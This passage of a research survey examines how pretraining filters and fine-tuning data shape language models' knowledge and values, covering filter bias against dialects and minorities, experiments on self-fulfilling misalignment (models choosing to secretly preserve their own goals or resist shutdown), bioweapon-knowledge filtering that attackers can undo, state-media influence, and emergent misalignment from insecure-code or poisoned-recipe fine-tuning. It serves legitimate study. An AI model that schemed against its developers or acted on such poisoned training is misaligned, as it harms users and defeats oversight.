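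Two problems make these figures less certain. The African American documents in the filter test were about a third shorter on average, and several quality classifiers score longer texts higher. More seriously, the labelling program, which both audits used, is often wrong. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers read 1,054 C4 texts that it had labelled African American. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with over 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore includes a good deal of text that isn't in the dialect.

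The readers also judged that 51% of the C4 texts with the dialect's features were probably not by native speakers. Most of these seemed to be machine-written, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. Loosening a filter would let in more such texts along with the genuine writing. Everyday speech did better than lyrics or tweets on 11 of the 16 filters, but few transcripts of it are online for a crawler to find.

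### Texts about women and minorities

C4's list is meant to remove obscene pages, but it also removes many others. Researchers auditing C4 sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither.

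In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked up the people named in five samples of Common Crawl, each of about 103,000 documents, and measured how seven filters affected the sentences about them. The table shows three of the filters. "Postcolonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Share of sentences removed | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
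|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier with Wikipedia as reference set | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Classifier with WebText as reference set | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list affects women most, as Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude of filtering in general, but the quality classifiers remove far more text, and more of that text is about men. A developer who used both kinds of filter would probably end up with a higher proportion of sentences about women than it started with.

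The audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps. C4's list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans. However, the team calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of its four filters had flagged, so they aren't removal rates. Suppose the list flags 10 in every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 10 more for the first group but only 1 more for the second. The list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 91% of those about the second, even though it flags both groups at the same rate.

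The same team asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. This supports the complaint that the filters are crude, but the exact figure is less informative because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

### Languages other than English

Outside English, researchers often can't tell whose writing a corpus contains. Sorting documents by language doesn't show, for example, how much of the French comes from Senegal. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller et al., 2026) tried to use web addresses to assign a country or territory to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, but succeeded for only 25.6%. Even the most confident labels matched the location declared on the page only 41.4% of the time.

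Applying the same rules to every language also produces unequal results. *propella-1* (2026) compares FineWeb-2 pages in six European languages, all processed by the same pipeline, and finds that their quality and how commercial they are differ by language. The likely cause is that people use the web differently in each language. A single cut-off can therefore be too strict for, say, Finnish and too lenient for Spanish.

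Classifiers can also fail outright. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three classifiers trained for an Arabic model. On one set of test pages, two of them had high accuracy but identified none of the good pages, which can happen when nearly all the pages are bad. The model's developers accept that their filtering loses some useful text but call its net effect "strongly positive". For Romanian, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering produced a better model but left too little text to train a large one. English has enough text to train large models even after such losses.

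### Whether unequal removal harms anyone

All these audits measure what the filters remove or what the corpora contain. None compares a model trained with the removed text to one trained without it, so they can't show whether filtering changes how a model treats the people concerned, as many discussions assume it does.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that all ten models it tested associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives when they appeared as potential roommates, and nine did so when they appeared as neighbours. The study attributes the pattern to web training data because the models came from several parts of the world. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that filtering caused the pattern. Models could learn the same prejudice from hostile pages that the filters kept, and the remedy would then be to remove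 more text.

The C4 audit found a similar correlation. A model built on C4 linked Arab people with bad qualities more often than it did Jewish people, and in C4 itself, 65.7% of the emotionally loaded words near "Arab" were positive, compared with 73.2% near "Jewish". The researchers say they haven't shown a causal link. This evidence, too, concerns text that the filters kept.

Restoring the removed text would not always change much, either. The African American label applies to 0.07% of C4's documents with the banned-word list and 0.11% without it, so the list makes the dialect scarcer but isn't the main reason it is scarce. The difference is still about 166,000 documents, which might help a model understand the dialect even if they didn't improve the model's attitudes.

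There is better evidence that filtering affects a model's abilities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on differently filtered versions of C4. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it and at answering most kinds of questions. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two 2021 studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities. So the worry has some support, though mostly from studies of toxicity filters, which remove much less text than quality classifiers do.

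Being included can also do harm. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more writing by African Americans without involving them could expose private information or help models caricature them. *AboutMe* notes that some people would rather not have their pages used.

### The case for preferring edited prose

Defenders of quality filtering mostly point to results. In the 2023 experiments on C4, filtering improved performance on nearly every task, though not on questions about books. It did this even though it removed more than 10% of the text, and removing text usually makes a model worse. The lowest-ranked pages also tend to be poor. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes the 25 that scored lowest as badly written or uninformative.

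Judging whether a filter is biased requires deciding what an equal outcome would be. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Bias to Positionality* that any charge of bias compares something with a standard, which people often leave unstated. If the standard is the unfiltered web, a filter that removed every group's writing at the same rate would preserve the web's imbalances. If the standard is the population, unequal internet access and the crawler contribute to the imbalance along with the filter.

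A developer who wants a model to answer factual questions has good reason to prefer edited prose. It is less clear that the classifiers select it, since GPT-3's couldn't distinguish reliable news from unreliable news. One reply is that GPT-3's classifier was only meant to separate prose from junk, not to rank good prose. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) supports this reply, finding that such classifiers help by discarding bad pages rather than by selecting pages that resemble the reference set. It also finds that they pick up irrelevant features such as length. These findings justify cutting the worst pages, but they give much less support for choosing among readable ones, as when a filter keeps a news correspondent's writing and removes a home inspector's.

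The performance argument also depends on what the tests cover. Deas and colleagues expect the usual benchmarks to contain hardly any African American Language, so a model could get worse at it without its scores falling. Similarly, *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study of models that learn from captioned images, in which keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but weakened the models' understanding of other cultures and their performance for poorer groups.

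## How far does the choice of pretraining texts fix a model's values?

To find out whether dropping a text changes how a model behaves, researchers have to train the same model on different corpora and compare the results. Few teams have done this because it is expensive. These teams each varied the texts on a single subject, such as AI, biological weapons or Chinese politics, and left the ordinary quality filters alone. Their experiments can show that the choice of texts can shape a model's values, but not how far GPT-3's or DCLM's filter did so.

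A corpus can affect what a model knows, what positions it takes on disputed questions, and what it does when it has a choice. Only the last two count as values, but knowledge is worth comparing with them because later training affects it differently.

### Texts about AI and what models choose to do

The web contains many descriptions of AIs that deceive people or turn on them, from the fictional HAL 9000 to the subjects of research papers on AI risk. A model told it is an AI assistant has to predict what such a character would do next, and it may draw on these examples. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the result self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it works for, such as by resisting shutdown.

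The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on four corpora, all based on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text:

- The first corpus had no changes.
- The second had almost no discussion of AI. A word filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team replaced it with repeats of other documents.
- The third had extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI does the wrong thing.
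- The fourth had about as many synthetic documents in which an AI does the right thing.

The synthetic documents looked like research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. The bad answer always offered the AI some advantage. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the team generated about 2,800 synthetic documents for each answer. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so those questions test whether an effect carries over to situations the documents didn't cover.

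All the models then had the same post-training. In the last two columns of the table, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last three rows show further models for which the synthetic documents were added only late in training.

| Share of misaligned choices | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
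|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad examples in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred the good option. Adding bad examples throughout removed that preference on the article questions and changed nothing on the textbook questions, which weakly supports the idea that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse. Removing the discussion of AI gives better support, because the model then chose the bad option less often on both sets of questions. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over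 almost completely to the textbook questions.

The effect of the good examples also lasted through post-training. The model that had seen them then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

The theory does not easily explain why the model trained on bad examples throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier for post-training to correct. But bad examples added late did lasting harm, so timing must matter too, and nobody yet knows why. The first model's rate of misaligned choices had also fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad examples in its training data was unchanged. The team trained only one model on each corpus, so chance may explain part of these results.

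Filtering added little once the corpus included the good examples. A model trained on both the filtered corpus and the good examples made misaligned choices 7% of the time after post-training with the same prompt, compared with 9% without the filter. With no such prompt, the filtered version did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%. A developer who wanted these results could leave everybody's writing about AI in the corpus and add some of its own. These results came with a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on seven benchmarks.

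It is less clear whether the model acquired good values in general. It had read thousands of documents about situations very like those in the test, and the textbook questions, although new, came from the same question-writer and dealt with similar dilemmas. The team also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well, despite containing more tokens than the late-stage synthetic documents. One explanation in the paper is that most of the words in fiction describe plot and scenery. Another is that the successful documents resembled the questions more closely.

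Personality tests support the same conclusion. The good examples lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly affected broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can't carry out the long tasks in which an AI would have a real chance to deceive anyone, so the multiple-choice test measures only which described action it favours, not how it would act.

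### Removing knowledge

The unfiltered model came from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could be kept ignorant of material relevant to biological weapons, even if someone later tried to teach it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

The team used Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Its stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used on the midtraining text, sent suspect documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless.

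The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. It first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. In a version where models judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

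The team then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over about 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, a safeguard of this kind that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, soon stopped working even when the team trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. Training on the same text did not affect the filtered models, because the articles contained none of the missing facts.

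When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could still use it. O'Brien (2026) has since worried that the paper was too optimistic, and now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models, because an attacker can supply the missing text in the prompt or in further training.

Evidence from a much larger model suggests a more modest effect. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a strong model can probably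 work out much of what a filter has removed, which is harder to do with an obscure fact about a virus.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the specialist documents with false information, then mixed these into midtraining, hoping the model being trained would learn the errors. This didn't work, and training filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores. The team suspects that the documents were too disconnected to teach a coherent false belief. Only removing text worked for controlling knowledge, but adding text worked much better than removing it for the choices that Tice and colleagues tested.

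### When bad text makes correction easier

The same contrast appears with toxic text. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues (not the DCLM team) trained models of under 2 billion parameters with and without toxic or otherwise harmful material, then gave them safety training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models trained on the cleaner corpora were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They also tested some of Maini's models themselves and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training.

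The proposed explanation is that a model has to be able to represent toxic language before it can learn to avoid it. Safety training can suppress toxicity if it is a distinct pattern inside the model, but has less to act on if the model was trained on little toxic text. This would fit the finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that removing toxic text makes models worse at recognising it, and also the examples of good behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*, many of which describe an AI considering the bad action before rejecting it.

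O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the explanation applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, rather than precise facts. Rudeness requires no special information, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. A laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them has little to reconstruct it from. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has run both experiments on the same models, but it accounts for the results better than a rule that filtering makes models safe.

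Keeping the bad text also carries a risk, though. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of bad examples in the pretraining of small models on artificial tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to misbehave on a few tasks. For tasks that were harder to learn, earlier exposure to the bad version helped the misbehaviour spread to other tasks. A model's familiarity with a behaviour, which helps a developer suppress it, may also help somebody else bring it back. The study used artificial tasks because repeating it with ordinary language would have cost too much.

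### Political leanings inside Llama 3.1

Post-training can also change what a model writes without removing what lies behind it. Tam (2026) studied this in *The Neutral Mask* using Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in base and post-trained versions.

The study built on a way of measuring partisanship inside the model. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this case. Researchers fed the post-trained version 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and looked for a set of weights that would reveal the writer's party. Writing h for the list and ω for the weights, the partisan score is

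s = h · ω

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Positive scores indicate Republican text and negative scores Democratic text. At the 18th of the 32 layers, a random Republican tweet outscored a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. The base model completed them in whatever voice the opening suggested. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own terms, and used "we" in one about the American Civil Liberties Union. Its completions included claims that abortion access should be a right and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained version completed the same openings with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments. The post-trained version's partisan scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, compared with −0.5 to 1.25 for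 the base model.

Tam concludes that post-training stopped the model's partisan structure from affecting its output but did not remove the structure. In earlier work on the post-trained version, artificially strengthening the partisan signal had made the model's writing more partisan, although sometimes in the wrong direction. So a user or developer who gets around the neutral style can still get partisan text from the model.

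The evidence that the structure exists after post-training is good, but the comparison with the base model is weaker because the weights came from the post-trained version. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic. Finding out how the base model represents party would require separate weights for that model.

The study also doesn't show that the corpus gave Llama a political stance. A model has to represent how Republicans and Democrats write to predict their tweets or to summarise both sides of an argument fairly. The base model's answers changed sides from one prompt to the next, so it had no consistent leaning that would count as a value. After post-training, the model retained information about partisanship that somebody could use to produce either stance. Removing that information would make the model worse at interpreting politics and probably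 wouldn't make it fairer.

Tam notes that the many studies that find language models lean left usually make the model agree or disagree with a statement. This format rules out the balanced answer the post-trained Llama gave when it could write freely, so it may account for part of the lean. The two-option questions in *Alignment Pretraining* call for the same caution, because a model couldn't ask its developers what they wanted or decline both options.

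### State media in the corpus

China provides the best evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's stance. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched articles in two sets. The first set contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and the second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

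About 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other sites copy the articles. A filter that blocked official web addresses would therefore miss most of this text. A quality classifier might well rate it highly because it is tidy and edited.

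To test the effect of such text, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. Each version then had standard post-training in English. The team asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared the answers with those of the original model.

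All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The original model and the one trained on random web pages both answered that China is an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some characters with Chinese, and present to some extent in English.

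The experiment is persuasive because the other two versions were also trained on Chinese text, which separates the effect of the scripts from that of the language. But it probably overstates the effect the scripts would have in an ordinary corpus. The articles came at the end of pretraining, when the bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* also had their largest effect, and the training data contained little other Chinese text to offset their effect.

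The team couldn't retrain commercial models, so it asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer about half the time. With an AI model as the judge, the share for questions about China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for a smaller Claude model to 88.2% for a larger one.

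These commercial models reproduced between 3% and 10% of a set of distinctive state-media phrases when given the first half of each. This suggests that their training data included such text, but doesn't establish that the text caused the difference in their answers. Chinese writing produced without state involvement may also be more favourable to China than English writing is, and developers may post-train their models less thoroughly in Chinese. In a comparison of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, which could also explain the result.

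Some models also leave out sensitive political content when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite two studies that found this self-censorship in Western models, and attribute it to a web that the Chinese government has shaped. Their explanation is plausible, and the problem would be hard for a curator to fix, because removing scripted articles doesn't restore criticism that censors deleted before it could be crawled.

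The effect of pretraining texts is hard to separate from other causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a model's political judgements vary with both its language and its region of origin, and notes that region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules. The Chinese government also requires companies to restrict political content, so a refusal by a model made in China may reflect that requirement as much as the model's training data.

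### Whether post-training dominates

Many developers treat pretraining as a source of abilities and leave values to post-training. If they are right, the choice of pretraining texts matters much less for values than the experiments on base models suggest. The table compares the main effects by the later training they persisted through.

| Effect of the corpus | Model size (parameters) | Test | Later training it survived |
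|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of biological weapons material | 6.9 billion | Multiple-choice questions | 305 million tokens on the missing subject |
| Fewer misaligned choices | 6.9 billion | Questions with two options | 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers |
| Partisan structure | 8 billion | Numbers inside the model | Meta's full post-training, which did make the output neutral |
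| Favourable answers about China | 13 billion | Comparison of written answers | Standard post-training in English |

Lasting ignorance is the best established of these effects, because the team tried hard to undo it. Nobody tried nearly as hard to undo the effects on conduct and stance. In post-training, Tice and colleagues used safety examples that dealt mainly with dangerous or abusive requests, not with AIs that deceive or seek power. The researchers also left out methods that leading companies now rely on, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Waight and colleagues post-trained their model in English but tested it in Chinese.

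The strongest evidence for the rival view is in the appendix of *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues tested other developers' post-trained models, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents. With no instruction about honesty or harm, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model made misaligned choices 15% of the time and its predecessor 17%. The rate was 13% for the team's own model with good examples and 35% for its unfiltered model. Olmo 3 was also pretrained on more than ten times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it shows that a developer can get a similar score without adding stories about well-behaved AI. For Llama 2, a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless cut the rate from 44% to 19%, about as large a drop as 5.5 billion tokens of good examples produced in the team's own models.

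Post-training may also be gaining influence. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' behaviour with people's in psychology experiments. Newer base models in Alibaba's Qwen family behaved more like people than older ones did, but post-training moved newer models further away from human behaviour. The change appeared in every type of experiment. So even if a corpus represents people well, the base model's behaviour is a poor guide to how the post-trained model will behave with users.

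Other work suggests that pretraining is harder to override. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which it was harder for post-training to remove behaviours from pretraining than the reverse. Tice and colleagues cite another study, which found that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour when trained further, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining. If that holds for the largest models, experiments on small ones understate the lasting influence of the corpus.

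A text's position in training can matter more than its share of the corpus, so post-training's tiny share of the tokens doesn't show that it matters little. Tice and colleagues cut misaligned choices from 45% to 1% by adding good examples in a short final stage, though these examples made up less than a thousandth of all the text their model had read. Later training can also wear such effects away. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless training eroded a behaviour when it came afterwards, but not when the researchers mixed it in from the start.

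The best explanation of these results is that post-training overrides the corpus mainly on the subjects developers target. Llama became neutral on American politics, where any slant would have been easy to notice. The model with good examples became slightly worse, from 9% to 13% when the prompt gave no moral instruction, after post-training that had little to do with its dilemmas. The commercial models still favoured China's government in Chinese, even though they had far more post-training than any of the experimental models.

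On this account, the pretraining corpus has the most lasting influence on a model's stances where developers rarely look. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of state media in web data for many languages and found it was as high as 17.8% in Uyghur, a minority language in western China. A developer would need Uyghur speakers to notice what a model had learned from that state media.

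## Who chooses the fine-tuning examples, and how much can a few of them change?

Developers can use post-training to override the pretraining corpus on subjects they target, and they do much of this through their choice of fine-tuning examples. An example can be a demonstration, which is a prompt with a reply for the model to imitate, or a preference pair, which is a prompt with two replies, one marked as better. Training on a preference pair makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. For early assistants, people wrote and ranked most of the replies. Models now do much of this work, sometimes by following a written set of principles.

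### What Olmo 3's examples contain

Ettinger and colleagues released the examples they used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday chat. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and reasoning | 470,000 | none |
| Chat and following exact instructions | 446,000 | 72,000 |
| Programming | 329,000 | 42,000 |
| Mathematics | 270,000 | 27,000 |
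| Using tools such as web search | 228,000 | none |
| Safety | 110,000 | 27,000 |
| Science | 104,000 | 35,000 |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 | 7,000 |
| Other | 95,000 | 51,000 |
| Total | 2.15 million | 260,000 |

Safety examples make up about 5% of the demonstrations and 10% of the pairs. Tice and colleagues, who fine-tuned their own models on the same mixture, report totals of 150,000 safety demonstrations and 270,000 pairs. Neither paper explains the difference.

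Most of the chat prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations. The Allen Institute (Ai2) built it by giving people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats, so Olmo 3 learned what users ask for largely from people who accepted those terms. The team limited WildChat to 35% of the preference prompts, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." It also removed requests for images and thinned out the basic greetings.

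Models wrote most of the replies. The team replaced answers by older OpenAI models with answers by GPT-4.1, and several OpenAI models made up about 200,000 of the tool-use conversations, including the user's side. Earlier, the team had trained the model on about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, much of it by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. One filter removed reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Filters rarely refer to values explicitly. The team listed no filter for any other country's political values, although American models wrote many of the replies.

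The team built the preference pairs without relying on anyone's preferences. For many pairs, it used a reply from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and a reply from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, as the rejected one. If the small model gave the more thoughtful answer to a question about assisted dying, the pair would still train Olmo 3 away from it. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged replies from several models. These pairs didn't help at first because nearly all the replies were good, so the team made sure to include weak models and used the worst reply as the rejected one. Training on both kinds of pair raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 60.4.

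These gains may have come with a slight loss of safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the model trained on demonstrations did so 3.0% of the time. Training on the preference pairs raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% for the finished model. This may be because a pair based on model size rewards the larger model's answer even when the smaller model was right to refuse.

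The team also relied on its own taste. It chose between candidate models partly by a "vibe test", in which staff asked questions and judged the answers. They almost always preferred a version that gave shorter, more direct replies, so the team accepted lower mathematics scores at that stage to get it. The staff who made these judgements probably influenced the model's manner more than any single dataset did.

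### Guidelines and constitutions

Developers write down their criteria in annotator guidelines, which are instructions for the people who write or rank replies, and in a constitution or specification, which describes how the finished model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a document of the second kind, and Anthropic has experimented with public input.

Guidelines are closer to the actual decisions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes extracts from the instructions it gave about 40 contractors. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking replies for training, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. Reading only the evaluation rules would therefore give the wrong idea of which replies the model had learned from. Even with shared instructions, two contractors agreed on the better reply only about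 73% of the time.

Developers can also generate examples directly from a constitution. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises it against one of the constitution's principles and rewrites it. The rewritten reply becomes a demonstration for fine-tuning. A model then compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, which provides preference data without a human judge.

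*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes the instructions behind a much smaller set of model-written examples, half of them on safety. The program labels each prompt as safety or general for the model that writes the replies. That model must "refuse clearly and redirect to a legitimate alternative" if the prompt is labeled safety, and answer helpfully if it is labeled general. Taken literally, these instructions make the reply depend only on the label, so a model trained on the examples would learn to refuse a novelist's harmless question about poison if it had ended up in the safety group.

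A published constitution doesn't show which prompts the developer chose, how many examples each principle received, which drafts were discarded, or how reviewers resolved conflicts between principles. Two companies could use the same constitution, with one applying it to 50,000 questions about dangerous chemistry and 50 about politics, and the other doing the reverse. Their models might behave quite differently.

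Olmo 3 has the opposite problem. Anyone can read the examples, but the standard behind the safety replies is hard to find. For the reasoning examples, the team reused safety prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3, and had DeepSeek R1 write the answers. The values in those answers therefore depend partly on what DeepSeek had taught its own model. Tam asks which values post-training encodes and whose they are. Even for a corpus this open, the best available answer is a list of models and datasets. The rejected replies don't clarify the standard much either, since many were rejected only because a small model wrote them.

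### Emergent misalignment

A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour well beyond their own subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

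The insecure code doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that in the original controls, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational material had the same effect. A natural interpretation is that the model learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, that it was willing to harm a user without saying so.

The original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing interesting results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a DeepSeek model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun, while the same model trained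 on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one of the two runs. The misconduct appeared late. In one run, the DeepSeek model had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before its other behaviour had measurably changed. In five of the seven affected runs, the developer could have stopped training before the misconduct appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill. Doing so requires the developer to test for misconduct during training on what may look like an ordinary programming task.

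Bad examples on other subjects can have stronger effects than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B became misaligned about 42% of the time after training on bad medical data, and another result in which insecure code had no effect on the same model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. So the low success rate with insecure code doesn't show that most open models are safe from bad examples in general.

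Nobody yet knows why the effects of such narrow training spread. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some researchers think the training strengthens a misaligned character already latent in the model, while others attribute the spread to the intent that the data implies or to the training process. The type of misconduct also depends on the data. Insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, and incorrect advice makes them give harmful recommendations. The measured rates are only rough, because they change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers.

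The result also depends on which model is fine-tuned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. A reviewer therefore can't assume that examples that leave one model unchanged will be safe for another.

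### Bad examples in a good mixture

Developers rarely train on bad examples alone, but even a minority of bad examples can cause misaligned answers to some questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-recipe datasets in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

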